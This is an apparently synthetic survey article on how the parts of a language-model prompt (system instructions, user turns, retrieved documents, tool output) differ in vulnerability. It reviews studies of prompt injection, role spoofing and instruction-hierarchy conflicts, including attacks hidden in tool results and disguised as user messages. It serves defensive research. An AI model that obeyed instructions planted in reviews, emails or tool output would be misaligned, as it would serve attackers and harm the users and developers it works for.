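# Differences in vulnerability between the parts of a language-model prompt

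## The parts of a prompt and what it means for one to be vulnerable

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and predicts how it continues. Someone who types a question into a chat window writes only a fraction of the prompt. Software supplies the rest, which can include the developer's standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, documents from a database and the output of other programs. The parts therefore come from different people, some of whom have no authority to instruct the model, such as the writer of a web page or the sender of an email that the model is summarising.

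Researchers test the parts of a prompt for vulnerability in different ways. Some delete a part and measure how much worse the answers get. Others plant an instruction in a part and count how often the model obeys it. A part can seem vulnerable in one test but not in the other, so a claim that "the system prompt is vulnerable" means little unless we know how the prompt was changed and what counted as a failure.

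### How an application builds a prompt

An online kitchenware shop might run a support assistant on a model it rents from an AI company. A customer writes that the lid of a new kettle has cracked, and asks whether other buyers have had the same problem and when a replacement could arrive. The shop's software then gathers four pieces of text.

| Part | What it holds | Message role | Who can write to it |
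|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | "You are a cheerful support agent"; answer questions about orders and products; never promise a refund above £50; stay under 100 words | system | The shop's staff |
| Customer message | The question about the kettle | user | Any customer |
| Retrieved review | A paragraph by an earlier buyer, which search software picked from the product page | user or tool, as the developer chose | Anyone who can post a review |
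| Tool result | The order record: delivery date, stock level, courier's estimate, delivery note | tool | The shop's database, and the customer who typed the delivery note |

A message role is the label a chat system puts on each message to show where it came from. "System" normally marks text from the developer, "user" marks text from the person typing, "assistant" marks the model's own earlier replies, and "tool" marks output from a program the model has called. Some models also have a separate label for their private reasoning.

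The model receives the four parts as one continuous string. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) bases its whole account of what goes wrong on this fact. A fixed set of formatting rules, called the chat template, joins the messages together. In the shop example, the string starts roughly with a marker that opens a message, the word "system", the shop's instructions and a marker that closes the message. The customer's question comes next, in the same format but with the word "user", and the pattern continues through the order record. The string ends with an opening marker and the word "assistant", after which the model writes its reply. The word that gives each message's role is called the role tag. Software converts the whole string, including the tags, into a single stream of tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model processes.

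Developers guarded early against customers typing fake markers into their messages. The genuine markers are special tokens that only the chat template can insert, and if a customer types the same characters, the software breaks them up into ordinary text. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the true source of any passage can therefore always be recovered by finding the most recent genuine marker and reading the role tag that follows it. A network with only two layers could do this, but large models often use other cues instead, such as how a passage sounds.

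The labels began as an improvised formatting habit, and nobody originally planned them as a security boundary. According to Ye and colleagues, people who wanted an answer from GPT-3 in 2020 typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into the prompt by hand, because its training text included dialogues in that format. ChatGPT turned this habit into tags that software inserts and users cannot edit. The tool role was added later to carry the results of simple function calls. Agents (models that act by calling tools, often many times in a row) now receive nearly everything from the outside world through it.

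Developers can also largely choose which part of a prompt holds which text. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) describe two ways to lay out a prompt that asks a model to judge whether a candidate's answer to a maths problem is correct. The candidate's text is untrusted. In the simpler layout, a single user message contains the instructions, the question, the reference answer and the candidate's text. In the other, the instructions go in the system message, the question and reference answer stay in the user message, and the candidate's text is presented as the result of a tool call that never took place. The two layouts have nearly the same content but label it differently. The shop's developer has the same choice about where to put the review. If the developer pastes it below the customer's question, it carries a "user" tag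 even though the user did not write it.

### Message roles and functional components

A prompt can be divided by message role or by the job each piece does. The second method gives functional components, which are the directive (the task itself), the persona, any worked examples, the output format, and additional information. The shop's system message contains several of these. "You are a cheerful support agent" is a persona, "answer questions about orders and products" is a directive, and the 100-word limit is an output format. The customer's message contains another directive and some information about a lid. The review and the order record are additional information.

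The two divisions cut across each other, so a result about one does not carry over to the other. A finding that models follow their system messages is not evidence about personas in particular, even though personas usually appear in system messages. Experimenters have to account for this when they design tests. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) studies conflicts between message roles, but every system message in its tests also has to contain a persona or a description of the business. The generic tests limit this to one line to keep unrelated context from confounding the comparison. The health, finance and retail tests use a full company prompt, which is more realistic but makes the results harder to interpret.

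Papers on how to word prompts often use "role" to mean the persona, as in "role prompting", while papers on security use it to mean the label on the message. A finding that "the role" is the least important part of a prompt may therefore be about the persona, in which case it has no bearing on whether the system tag matters.

### The intended order of authority

The instruction hierarchy is the intended order of authority among message roles, usually system over user over tool output. It determines which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. McCauley and colleagues credit its formal statement to Wallace and colleagues (2024), and they separate it from plain instruction following, which concerns whether a model can carry out a single instruction. If the customer demands an £80 refund, the assistant should keep to the shop's £50 limit. If a line in the review tells the assistant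 to recommend a rival shop, the assistant should not follow that line, because reviewers have no authority to instruct it.

OpenAI sets out its order of authority in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. It announced the current edition on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both, with a "chain of command" to settle conflicts. In an earlier post, *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI says that every instruction and policy has an authority level, and that the model should "prioritize the letter and spirit of higher-authority instructions" when they conflict. Neither developers nor users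 can override some rules. Others are defaults that users can override, so a user who asks to be roasted can generally get a roast despite a general policy against abuse.

Gros and Gleave report that the Model Spec in force in April 2026 ranked system messages above user messages and user messages above tool messages, and gave tool messages "no authority". OpenAI also supports a "developer" role between system and user, though Gros and Gleave think fewer people have adopted it. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reviewed the changes in the October edition and judged it "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one, so the ranking very probably still stands.

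*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models, sets a looser order. It names three "principals", the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, operators (the businesses and developers who build on the model, usually through the system message) and users. Claude should trust them in roughly that order, but "this is not a strict hierarchy". Users have some entitlements that operators cannot remove, and Claude should trust an operator less if it asks for something clearly harmful. An operator can also give users as much trust as it has itself, but no more. Tool results, documents and search results are not principals, and Claude should treat instructions inside them "as information rather than as commands that must be heeded". If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not simply follow them, but may take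 their presence into account when deciding what to do.

This wording attaches authority to people more than to tags. Suppose the shop's developer has pasted the review under the customer's question, in one user message. The tag would give the review a customer's authority, but under Anthropic's text it has none, because a document is only information, whoever passes it on. Anthropic also says Claude should be wary of giving more than a user's trust to unverified text in the user's turn that purports to come from the operator. The exception is a request for more caution, such as a request not to swear, which is harmless whoever wrote it.

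Both documents describe an aim. In the preface to the online edition of Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Developers train their models to respect the order, with mixed success. A prompt injection is an attempt to exploit the gap between the order on paper and the model's behaviour, using text that gets the model to follow instructions the text's author had no authority to give. The injection is direct if the user types it, as when a customer poses as the shop's manager and writes that the refund limit no longer applies. It is indirect if it arrives in outside content, as when a reviewer leaves a sentence addressed to the assistant, to be retrieved when another customer asks a question. The user is usually the victim of an indirect injection.

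### Four questions about one prompt

*Sensitivity* is how much the model's output worsens when someone alters or deletes a part, whether or not that person is an attacker. Deleting the order record from the kettle prompt leaves the assistant unable to say when the replacement will come, so the record would score high. Deleting the word "cheerful" makes the reply only a little less warm, so the persona would score low. Sensitivity measures how much the answer depends on a part, not whether the model would follow instructions in it.

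*Override* occurs when a model follows an instruction in one part of the prompt over a conflicting instruction in a part with more authority. Measuring it requires two parts, so the claim that "system instructions are easy to override" is incomplete without naming the part that overrides them. McCauley and colleagues therefore run two separate sets of tests. In their system-against-user tests, the system message forbids something, such as a particular word, and the user either asks for it outright or makes an innocent-looking request that leads to it. If the model may not write "example", for instance, the user might ask it to illustrate a point with a few examples. In their user-against-tool tests, the user wants something ordinary, like a summary of recent emails, and the tool's output contains a conflicting instruction.

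The *placement effect* is the change in how often a model obeys the same instruction when a researcher moves it from one part of the prompt to another. The shop could put "mention the spring sale" in the system message, then in the customer's message, then in the review, and count the mentions each time. This test doesn't require conflicting instructions, since nothing else in the prompt forbids mentioning a sale. Keeping the wording constant makes the comparison clean, but the result is weaker evidence about security, because a model might follow an instruction in the review to mention a sale and still refuse one to break the refund limit.

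*Exposure* is who can write to a part in a working system, and how easily. It depends on how the shop has set up the system, so testing the model can't measure it. Only staff can edit the system instructions. Any customer can write a user message, but it normally reaches only that customer's own conversation. A competitor can write a review without ever talking to the assistant, and that review may appear in thousands of other people's conversations. Customers can also write to the order record, because they fill in the delivery note themselves.

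The same piece of text can be vulnerable in one sense and not in another. Deleting the review barely changes the reply to the kettle question, so a sensitivity study would rate it as nearly irrelevant. But strangers can write the review, and if the model tends to act on instructions it finds there, an attacker would choose that part. Losing the refund rule from the system instructions could be expensive, but almost nobody outside the shop can delete it. Neither fact settles whether a customer can talk the assistant out of the rule, which is a matter of override. If a tool returns only the number of kettles in stock, the model might obey nine out of ten instructions placed in its output. That would be a terrible placement result, but it would hardly matter as long as nobody could get a sentence into the stock count.

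They also change for different reasons. A new version of the model can change the sensitivity, override and placement results without affecting exposure. Opening the review page to unregistered visitors changes exposure but leaves the other three results the same.

### Success rates, compliance rates and their baselines

Sensitivity studies usually report a drop in answer quality, while studies of attacks mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the study's own definition of success. Those definitions vary a lot, even within one paper. Gros and Gleave have models act as judges on three tasks. On the maths task, an attack succeeds if the judge marks a non-answer correct. On a task scored out of ten, it succeeds if the judge gives five or more. On a task that compares two responses, it succeeds only if the attacker's response wins outright. A 50% success rate on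 one task is therefore not equivalent to 50% on another.

Measured vulnerability also depends on how a study averages its attacks. Gros and Gleave ran 18 automated searches for an attack against each combination of task, model and prompt layout. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the maths task, with the untrusted text in a mock tool result, the best attack from each search succeeded 60% of the time on average, but the 75th percentile was 97%. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the higher figure is closer to what a shop owner should worry about.

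Studies of override tend to report a compliance rate, the share of conflict tests in which the model follows the higher-authority instruction. McCauley and colleagues score each test as a pass or a fail, using programmed checks where they can and another model as judge where they cannot, and weight the results so that categories with many tests do not dominate. A model can fail a test without following the lower-authority instruction, so subtracting the compliance rate from 100% can overstate the share of successful attacks. In the strictest version of their system-against-user tests, for example, the model has to obey the constraint and also produce a scripted refusal, so a model that obeyed the constraint but refused in its own words would fail.

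Any of these rates can mislead without a baseline, and two baselines matter. One is how often the model fails when nobody is attacking. Suppose the shop tests two assistants with a planted review designed to make them give the wrong delivery date. Assistant A gets the date wrong in 30 of 100 conversations and assistant B in 20. When the shop repeats the test with an ordinary review, A gets 24 wrong and B gets 2. The attack added about 6 errors to A's total and 18 to B's, so B is more vulnerable to it, even though A makes more errors in both tests.

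For this purpose, McCauley and colleagues include 365 tests without a conflict among their 2,688 and report them separately. Gros and Gleave ran their layouts on non-adversarial inputs and found that, on the marks-out-of-ten task, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 often wrote its score in a format the scoring program could not read. The readable share ranged from 32% to 72% depending on the layout. They left that model out of the comparison for that task because unreadable scores can make an attack look less successful.

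The other baseline is how often the model obeys the same request when it comes from the user. Suppose the request is to send a copy of the order to a new email address. When the request is hidden in a review, assistant C complies in 20 of 100 trials and assistant D in 30. When the customer makes the request openly, C complies in 20 and D in 90. C therefore obeys the review as often as it obeys the customer, a ratio of 100%, while D's ratio is 33%. C has the lower raw rate because it rarely sends orders to new addresses, whoever asks, and there is no sign that it distinguishes between the review and the customer's message.

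Edelman and colleagues found this reversal in real models. They used tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, and hid malicious requests in tool output, disguised as messages from the user. Claude Sonnet 5 carried out 43.2% of these requests and Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7%. When the user made the same requests, Sonnet 5 carried out 65.5% and Opus 5 carried out 28.6%. The rate for forged messages was therefore 65.9% of the rate for real ones in Sonnet 5 and 103.6% in Opus 5, so Opus 5 had the better raw score but treated forged and real messages alike. The attacker in this test could insert any characters, including ones that some real tools would filter out, so the rates are a poor guide to any particular product. The comparison between the two models is less affected because both faced the same conditions.

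In a second test, they avoided the problem by drawing the user's tasks and the attacker's tasks from the same pool of harmless tasks. An agent that will forward an email for its user has no reason to object to the task itself, so if it refuses the attacker's request, the reason is much more likely to be where the request came from.

The raw rate is still useful to a shop that wants to know how many orders will go to strangers. By that measure, assistant C, with 20, does less damage than D, with 30. The ratio better indicates whether a model can tell the parts of its prompt apart, and therefore what might happen once an attacker finds a request that C does not refuse.

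## Experiments that alter one part of the prompt at a time

Early research on prompt robustness tested how well models tolerate the typos, missing words and odd phrasing that people put in prompts. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) split each input into a prompt that states the task and a sample for the model to work on, such as a film review to classify as positive or negative. Half of their prompts also included three worked examples. They then used seven automated methods to alter the prompt while leaving the sample unchanged. Some methods introduced typos, some swapped words for near-synonyms, and one added pointless phrases such as "and true is true" at the end.

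The researchers measured harm as a performance drop rate, the share of its original score that a model loses. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the drop rate is 25%. Word swaps did the most harm, with an average drop of about a third across 13 datasets. Averaged over all the methods, Vicuna-13B, a small open model, lost 69% of its score and GPT-4 lost 8%. GPT-4 had an easier test, however, because it faced only prompts that the researchers had tuned against ChatGPT.

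Zhu and colleagues also compared types of prompt. Prompts that stated the task plainly lost 33% without examples and 21% with them. Prompts that gave the model a persona, such as a translator or an adviser, lost 34% and 21%. Examples therefore seem to protect a prompt, probably because they still show the model what to do when the instruction is garbled. But Zhu and colleagues compared whole prompts and never damaged a persona while leaving the task sentence next to it intact, so we can't tell from their results which of the two matters more.

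Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) set out to fill this gap in *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*. They criticize the PromptRobust study for assuming that prompts are "value-neutral" and for treating them as "flat, undifferentiated text". The second criticism fairly describes how the study ran its attacks, but the first is overstated. In PromptRobust, Zhu and colleagues argued that the instruction matters more than the sample, because one bad instruction can spoil the answers to every sample that follows it. They also deleted single words to see which ones the models relied on. They did not test the relative importance of the components, but that does not mean they assumed all components matter equally.

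### Five components and five kinds of damage

Zheng and colleagues used prompts from four datasets, each with a different task. The tasks were judging whether a passage answers a medical question, translating text (from Latin, in the paper's example), determining how many edits would make a password strong, and writing Python code. Where a prompt lacked one of the five functional components, the researchers added it. This makes the prompts somewhat artificial, because deleting a persona the researchers had added only restores the original prompt.

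The PromptAnatomy software cuts a prompt into sentences at full stops and question marks. A language model such as GPT-4o then labels each sentence as persona, directive, additional information, output format or examples, using up to two sentences on either side as context. A second pass catches sentences the first missed, and human reviewers check the labels.

A companion method, ComPerturb, alters one component of a prompt and leaves the others unchanged. It can insert stray symbols at 10% of token positions, replace 10% of words with synonyms, delete 10% of words, reword one sentence, or delete the whole component. The researchers tested each kind of change on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and Gemma 3-12B.

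They report every result with and without a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. They divide each damaged prompt's perplexity by that of the original, rank the prompts by this ratio and keep the top 20%. A high ratio means that the damage has made the text read less like ordinary language, so the procedure they describe would favor less plausible prompts, although they present the filter as a way of keeping the prompts plausible. The unfiltered results are therefore a better guide to typical damage.

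The definition of a successful attack depends on the task. For the medical questions and the passwords, an attack succeeds if the model's output does not contain the correct answer. For translation, it succeeds if the output scores below 20 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely the wording matches a reference translation. For code, GPT-4o judges whether the program is correct. Their formula for the attack success rate does not exclude samples that a model would have got wrong without the attack.

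Zheng and colleagues published the study at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the models and datasets. "Mild changes" covers every kind of damage except deleting the whole component.

| Part altered | Mild changes, no filter | Deletion, no filter | Mild changes, filtered | Deletion, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 59.7–61.3% | 84.7% | 65.0–69.4% | 87.9% |
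| Additional information | 54.8–56.0% | 61.8% | 60.6–64.0% | 72.5% |
| Output format | 52.8–54.0% | 54.6% | 60.5–64.1% | 64.8% |
| Examples | 52.7–54.4% | 54.8% | 58.5–62.8% | 67.8% |
| Persona | 51.8–53.0% | 53.4% | 58.3–62.2% | 63.9% |
| Control group | 54.2–54.7% | 61.4% | 61.2–62.6% | 69.8% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that components differ in robustness, with the directive and the additional information most vulnerable and the persona and output format relatively safe. Deleting the directive does stand out, but most of the other differences are small, and the control group's rate is so high that the part altered can't explain most of the failures. They also conclude that changes of meaning do more harm than stray symbols, but these averages give this very little support. Stray symbols in the directive produced a rate of 60.4%, compared with 59.7% for synonyms.

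### What the control group measured

The paper describes the control as a condition that alters "no semantically meaningful component" and says that it has the lowest success rates. But in the table, the persona, the output format and the examples all have lower rates than the control when the filter is not used. Deletion also raises the control's rate from about 55% to 61.4%, which is strange if the deleted text had no meaning.

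The appendix describes the five kinds of damage in detail but does not define the control. For every kind of damage, the unfiltered control rate is within 0.7 percentage points of the unweighted average of the rates for the five components. We would expect this if the control damaged the prompt without regard to component, sometimes altering the directive and sometimes altering a part where damage is harmless.

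Another table in the paper supports this reading. The attack's unfiltered average over the five models is 65.2% with PromptAnatomy and 56.0% without it. The averages over all five kinds of damage are nearly the same, at 65.2% for the directive and 55.9% for the control. So the control is very probably the same attack without the division into components, and the 9.2-point gain that Zheng and colleagues credit to PromptAnatomy comes from aiming at the directive.

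If so, it is not surprising that the persona scored below the control, because damage to a random part of the prompt will sometimes hit the task. But the study then reports no baseline for undamaged prompts, and the best substitute is the persona row. If mild damage to a persona does no harm, the models failed about 52% of these tasks even with undamaged prompts. Mild damage to the directive would then add about 8 percentage points to the failure rate, deleting the directive would add about 32, and mild damage to the format or the examples would add about 1.

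The same problem is clearer in the results for a single model. When Zheng and colleagues put stray symbols in the persona, Qwen2.5-14B failed 71.1% of the translations and 39.2% of the medical questions. When they put the symbols in the directive, it failed 74.8% and 41.5%. The failure rate therefore differed by more than 30 points between tasks but by less than 4 between components. The BLEU threshold may explain part of the difference between tasks, since a sound translation can score poorly if its wording differs from the reference.

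### What each component contained

In the annotated prompts, the "directive" includes both a command, such as "Translate this passage", and the material that the command applies to. This material is the Latin passage in the translation prompt, the password in the password prompt, and the file to edit in the coding prompt. Deleting the directive therefore leaves the model with a persona, some background, a format and a few examples of other problems.

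Qwen2.5-14B then unsurprisingly failed 99.5% of the translations. Its 96.5% failure rate on the medical questions is more revealing, because the answer is always yes or no and a guess would be right about half the time. The model must mostly have stopped answering yes or no, perhaps because it sensibly asked for the missing question. On the coding task it failed only 67.0% of the time, so about a third of its programs passed even though it had apparently seen neither the file nor the requested change. This casts some doubt on the criteria GPT-4o applied as a judge.

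The results for additional information also depend on what the researchers put under that label. In the password prompt, it includes the rules for a strong password, and without the filter, deleting it made Qwen2.5-14B fail 92.1% of the time. In the medical prompt, it is a reminder to check that the answer is relevant and complete, and deleting it led to a 40.7% failure rate, below the control's 47.0%. The average for this component combines both cases.

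The boundary between the two components is also inconsistent. The paper reports complete agreement among its human annotators, but it labels the same password prompt in two different ways. The request for the minimum number of operations is part of the directive in one version and part of the additional information in the other. If the dataset follows the second version, deleting the "additional information" also deletes part of the task.

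### Whether other studies find the same ranking

In *Deconstructing In-Context Learning* (2024), Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues had already divided prompts into components and found almost the opposite order. They tested ten models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 2-70B, on ten datasets. Each prompt had a task instruction, four worked examples and a short question repeated after every example and at the end.

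The scores depended almost entirely on the examples. OPT-30B, a model from Meta, scored 38.3 with examples and no instructions, but only 2.7 with instructions and no examples. Deleting the answers from the examples cut the score of another model, GPT-J, from 42.6 to 0.2. Yet the answers did not have to be correct. Replacing them with wrong answers from the same set of options lowered the scores of nine of the ten models by at most 6%, whereas replacing them with random words brought nearly all the scores close to zero. The examples seem to have shown the models what kind of word to reply with.

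Instructions mattered much less. When Shivagunde and colleagues replaced all of them with random words, OPT-66B lost only 3.3 points. Llama 2-70B lost 16.3, which fits the finding that larger models generally depend more on what the prompt means. Many of the ten models were trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions, so it makes sense that they relied on patterns in the examples. Zheng and colleagues tested later models that were trained to follow instructions, which probably explains much of the reversal.

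Newer studies mostly find that the task description matters a lot. *The Brittle Compass* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models classify Slovak media coverage of migration, and removed the task description, the examples or both. Removing both cut the F1 score, which penalises missed cases and false alarms, by 50% to 77%. Removing only the examples lowered GPT-4o's score by less than 1%, had no effect on GPT-4.1-mini's and raised GPT-4.1-nano's by 17.7%. GPT-4.1-nano is the smallest of the GPT-4.1 models. The study concludes that explicit instructions are essential and examples are optional.

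That conclusion does not hold for every task. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) gave an agent built on Qwen3-32B examples of how to break a hard question into smaller ones. Removing the examples caused large drops on all four benchmarks. Replacing them with a written statement of the same principles led to a lower F1 score than supplying nothing. A model can classify a news article from a one-line instruction, but it may need examples to carry out an unfamiliar procedure.

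The output format is usually among the parts that matter least, as it was for Zheng and colleagues. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested how well two Gemma 4 models identified the meaning of a word in a sentence, and found that requiring answers in JSON, a structured data format, even lowered accuracy by about a point. The useful additions were the surrounding sentences and a list of synonyms, which together closed 75% of the gap between a minimal prompt and a rich one on the smaller model and 94% on the larger.

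There is less evidence on personas. *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) used an automatic optimiser to improve prompts segment by segment, then removed segments from the finished prompts. Over five datasets, removing the persona lowered the average score by 0.029, nearly as much as removing the format instructions (0.035). On one reading-comprehension dataset, however, the prompt did better without the persona. The optimiser had already tuned each segment to fit the others, so removing almost any segment was likely to lower the score.

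Studies that reword a component without changing its meaning find very little damage. *RegioZH* (2026), a test of how well models understand regional varieties of Chinese, tried three wordings of each instruction on five models. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 0.87 points and never exceeded 1.5. *SCRIBE* (2026) asked models to rate how strongly words are associated with properties. Rewording the relation, changing the rating scale or adding an instruction to consider the word's meaning changed the correlation with human ratings by at most 0.015. In Zheng and colleagues' study, rewording a sentence of the directive raised the failure rate only about 5 points above the control group's. The 59.9% success rate they report for this rewording is the total failure rate.

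The only part of the ranking that recurs with any regularity is that the task and its essential information matter more than the format. Where the examples rank depends on the model and the task, and the evidence that the persona is the safest component comes largely from one study.

### Components that can stand in for one another

A component can look dispensable when it is deleted on its own if another component carries the same information. *PRIME* (2026), a study of algorithmic reasoning, removed parts of an optimised prompt given to models of three sizes and also reported the effect of removing all of them together.

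| Accuracy | 8B model | 30B model | 120B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 83.8% | 94.3% | 96.4% |
| Without format specification | 79.2% | 92.1% | 95.7% |
| Without worked examples | 72.1% | 89.7% | 94.1% |
| Without list of constraints | 65.4% | 85.2% | 91.8% |
| Without checking procedure | 58.9% | 78.6% | 88.3% |
| Without any of the four | 24.3% | 45.2% | 57.8% |

In the smallest model, the four separate losses add up to 59.6 points, almost exactly the 59.5 points lost when all four components are removed together. In the largest model, the separate losses add up to only 15.7 points, but the model loses 38.6 points when all four are removed. The larger model can apparently infer missing components from the rest of the prompt, until too little is left. Deleting only one component at a time would therefore suggest that large models hardly need these components.

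A prompt that keeps more of its text can also score lower. In experiments by Shivagunde and colleagues, OPT-30B scored 40.9 when the researchers removed the short questions from the whole prompt, but only 21.4 when they removed them from the examples and kept the one at the end. The score probably fell because the final problem no longer looked like the examples before it.

In *Spurious Prompts* (2026), an automatic search found prompts that had nothing to do with a reasoning test but still raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. The prompts contained components such as a role, a duty and a prohibition, and accuracy fell whenever any one of them was missing. A component can therefore affect the answers even if it is irrelevant to the question.

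One remedy is to test components in many combinations. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among its contributors. If v(s) is the score of a prompt with the set of components s, adding component i changes the score by v(s ∪ {i}) − v(s). The Shapley value of i is a weighted average of this change over all sets s that do not contain i.

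Suppose a prompt scores 90 with an instruction and examples, 88 with only the instruction, 86 with only the examples and 25 with neither. Either part alone adds more than 60 points, but deleting one from the full prompt makes it seem unimportant. The score falls by only 4 points without the instruction and 2 without the examples. The instruction's Shapley value is 33.5, the average of the 63 points it adds to an empty prompt and the 4 it adds to one with examples. The examples' value is 31.5, and the two values add up to the full gain of 65.

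The number of combinations doubles with each added component. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components in an agent's scaffolding (the instructions and software around the model). It found 183 cases in which a component helped a larger set more than a smaller one, so choosing components one at a time was unreliable. The interference among components also reversed between models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

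Testing more combinations doesn't help if the measure misses the damage. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) deletes a component and counts how often the answer changes. In one example, the model must calculate how many hours some workers need to finish a puzzle. Deleting the size of the puzzle and the workers' speeds makes the calculation impossible, but only one of five answers changed. The right answer was a small number of hours, and the model guessed small numbers. Deleting the request to convert the units changed all five answers, so by this count a formatting detail mattered five times as much as the facts of the problem.

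### Why sensitivity does not show who could take control

All these experiments measure sensitivity, but an attacker usually wants something more specific than a worse answer. For example, someone who plants text in an email might want the assistant to forward a password to a particular address. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, any wrong answer counts as a successful attack, including a reply that asks for the missing Latin passage.

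The experiments also assume that the attacker can delete or scramble the developer's directive. Outsiders can normally only add text elsewhere, and anyone who did have this access could simply write a new directive.

PromptRobust comes closest to this situation, since two of its seven methods added text to the end of the prompt and left the original words in place. These two methods were the weakest, with average drops of 11% and 12%. But the additions were random strings and empty phrases that contained no commands, so the result does not show how a model would respond to an added command. Zhu and colleagues say they wanted to imitate plausible user errors, and they distinguish their work from research on prompt injection.

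A test of override also has to separate text by who wrote it, and dividing a prompt into functional components doesn't do that. In the translation prompts of Zheng and colleagues, the directive contains both the developer's request to translate and the Latin passage. In a working translation service, a stranger could easily have written the passage but would have no access to the request. The 84.7% success rate for deleting the directive comes from removing the request and the passage together.

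## Experiments that put instructions in different parts into conflict

Outsiders who want to override the developer's instructions can rarely delete them, so they have to get the model to disobey. Conflict experiments reproduce this situation by putting a rule in one part of the prompt and an instruction to break it in a part with less authority, then measuring the compliance rate.

*Hierarchical Alignment* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines such a conflict formally. Let φ(I) be the condition that an answer must meet to satisfy instruction I. A lower-level instruction L conflicts with a higher-level instruction H if φ(L) entails ¬φ(H), meaning that every answer that satisfies L violates H. In the paper's example, the system message requires all answers to be in JSON and the user asks for plain text. No answer can satisfy both, so the model should follow the system message and answer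 in JSON. This conflict involves no attack, and the user may not know about the JSON rule.

Many tests of tool output do not fit this definition. For example, a user might ask for a summary of recent emails, one of which tells the model to end its reply with a particular emoji. The model can easily do both. The only problem with the emoji instruction is that the sender of an email has no authority to give it. Such tests have a large effect on the results.

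### Earlier results

*IHEval* (Zhihan Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 3,538 examples, with three versions of each task. The reference version put all the instructions in a single user message. The aligned version spread them over several message roles without any contradiction. The conflict version added a contradictory instruction in a part with less authority. GPT-4o scored 91.9%, 91.0% and 70.0% respectively, so dividing the prompt into roles barely changed its score, while the conflict lowered it by about 21 points. Llama 3.1-70B scored 92.3% in the reference version but 14.0% in the conflict version. The best open model in the conflict version, Qwen-2 72B, scored 47.8%.

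GPT-4o's conflict scores varied much more with the task than with the roles involved. In the benchmark's seven kinds of test in which a user contradicts the system message, it scored from 38.3% on a text-generation task to 99.7% on a classification task, with an average of about 72%. It scored 63.8% and 62.5% on the two kinds in which a tool's output contradicts the user. Judged on the text-generation task alone, GPT-4o would appear to resist tools better than users.

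The wording of the instructions also affected the scores. On the text-generation task, the models averaged 28.3% when both instructions were mild, 50.6% when only the system message was strict, and 10.4% when only the user's instruction was. Stating the order of authority in the system message hardly helped. Llama 3.1-70B rose from 14.0% to 17.1%, and GPT-4o's score on the tool tasks fell from 63.2% to 56.0%. The position of the conflicting instruction mattered as well, even when its role stayed the same. In a test with two user turns, six models averaged 59.5% when the user contradicted the system message only in the first turn, but 17.7% when the user did so in both turns.

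These results don't show whether a model whose behaviour matches the system message is obeying it or would have behaved that way anyway. Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Control Illusion* by adding pairs of incompatible constraints, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences", to 100 ordinary writing tasks. They put each constraint in the system message in one condition and in the user message in the other. A model that obeys the system message should switch between long and short answers when the constraints are swapped, whereas a model that writes long answers in both conditions is following a habit.

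The models' habits explained much of how they resolved the conflicts. An earlier version of *Control Illusion* (2025) reports that all six models tended to write in lower case rather than capitals and to produce more than ten sentences, whichever message asked for it. Other habits varied by model, with Qwen2.5-7B strongly favouring texts of under 50 words and Llama 3.1-8B favouring texts of over 300. GPT-4o followed the system message's constraint most often, but still in only 47.0% of tests, while Llama 3.1-8B did so in 6.8%.

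The researchers then labelled the two constraints and told the models which one to prefer. This raised GPT-4o's compliance to 71.4% with the explanation in the system message and to 75.1% with it in the user message. All six models did better with the explanation in the user message, which has less authority. The models could evidently follow a stated priority order, but the system tag alone did not convey one. In the published version, Geng and colleagues add that appeals to authority, expertise or consensus influenced the models more than the difference between system and user roles did.

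### A larger test of newer models

McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer ran the largest of these experiments. In 499 of their 2,688 scenarios a user contradicts the system message, in 1,824 a tool's output contradicts the user, and the rest contain no conflict. They tested 24 models, some with several settings for how much private reasoning the model does before it answers, giving 32 configurations. They ran every scenario five times on each configuration, for about 430,000 trials.

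The tests of tool output come in two forms. In the simpler form, the researchers write the beginning of the conversation, including a tool call and its result, and the model only writes the next reply. The result is an email, calendar entry, file or web page containing the attacker's instruction. In the other form, the model works in a simulation as a coding agent, shopping assistant or health support agent, and chooses which tools to call. The attacker's text is somewhere the model has to read to do its job, such as a product description. The model called the necessary tool in 98.3% of these trials, so it rarely passed only because it never saw the attack.

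Compliance averaged 84.6% across the 32 configurations when users contradicted the system message and 69.6% when tool outputs contradicted the user. In the scenarios without a conflict, the configurations passed 96.6% of the system tests and 98.3% of the tool tests, so poor general ability explains very little of the failure.

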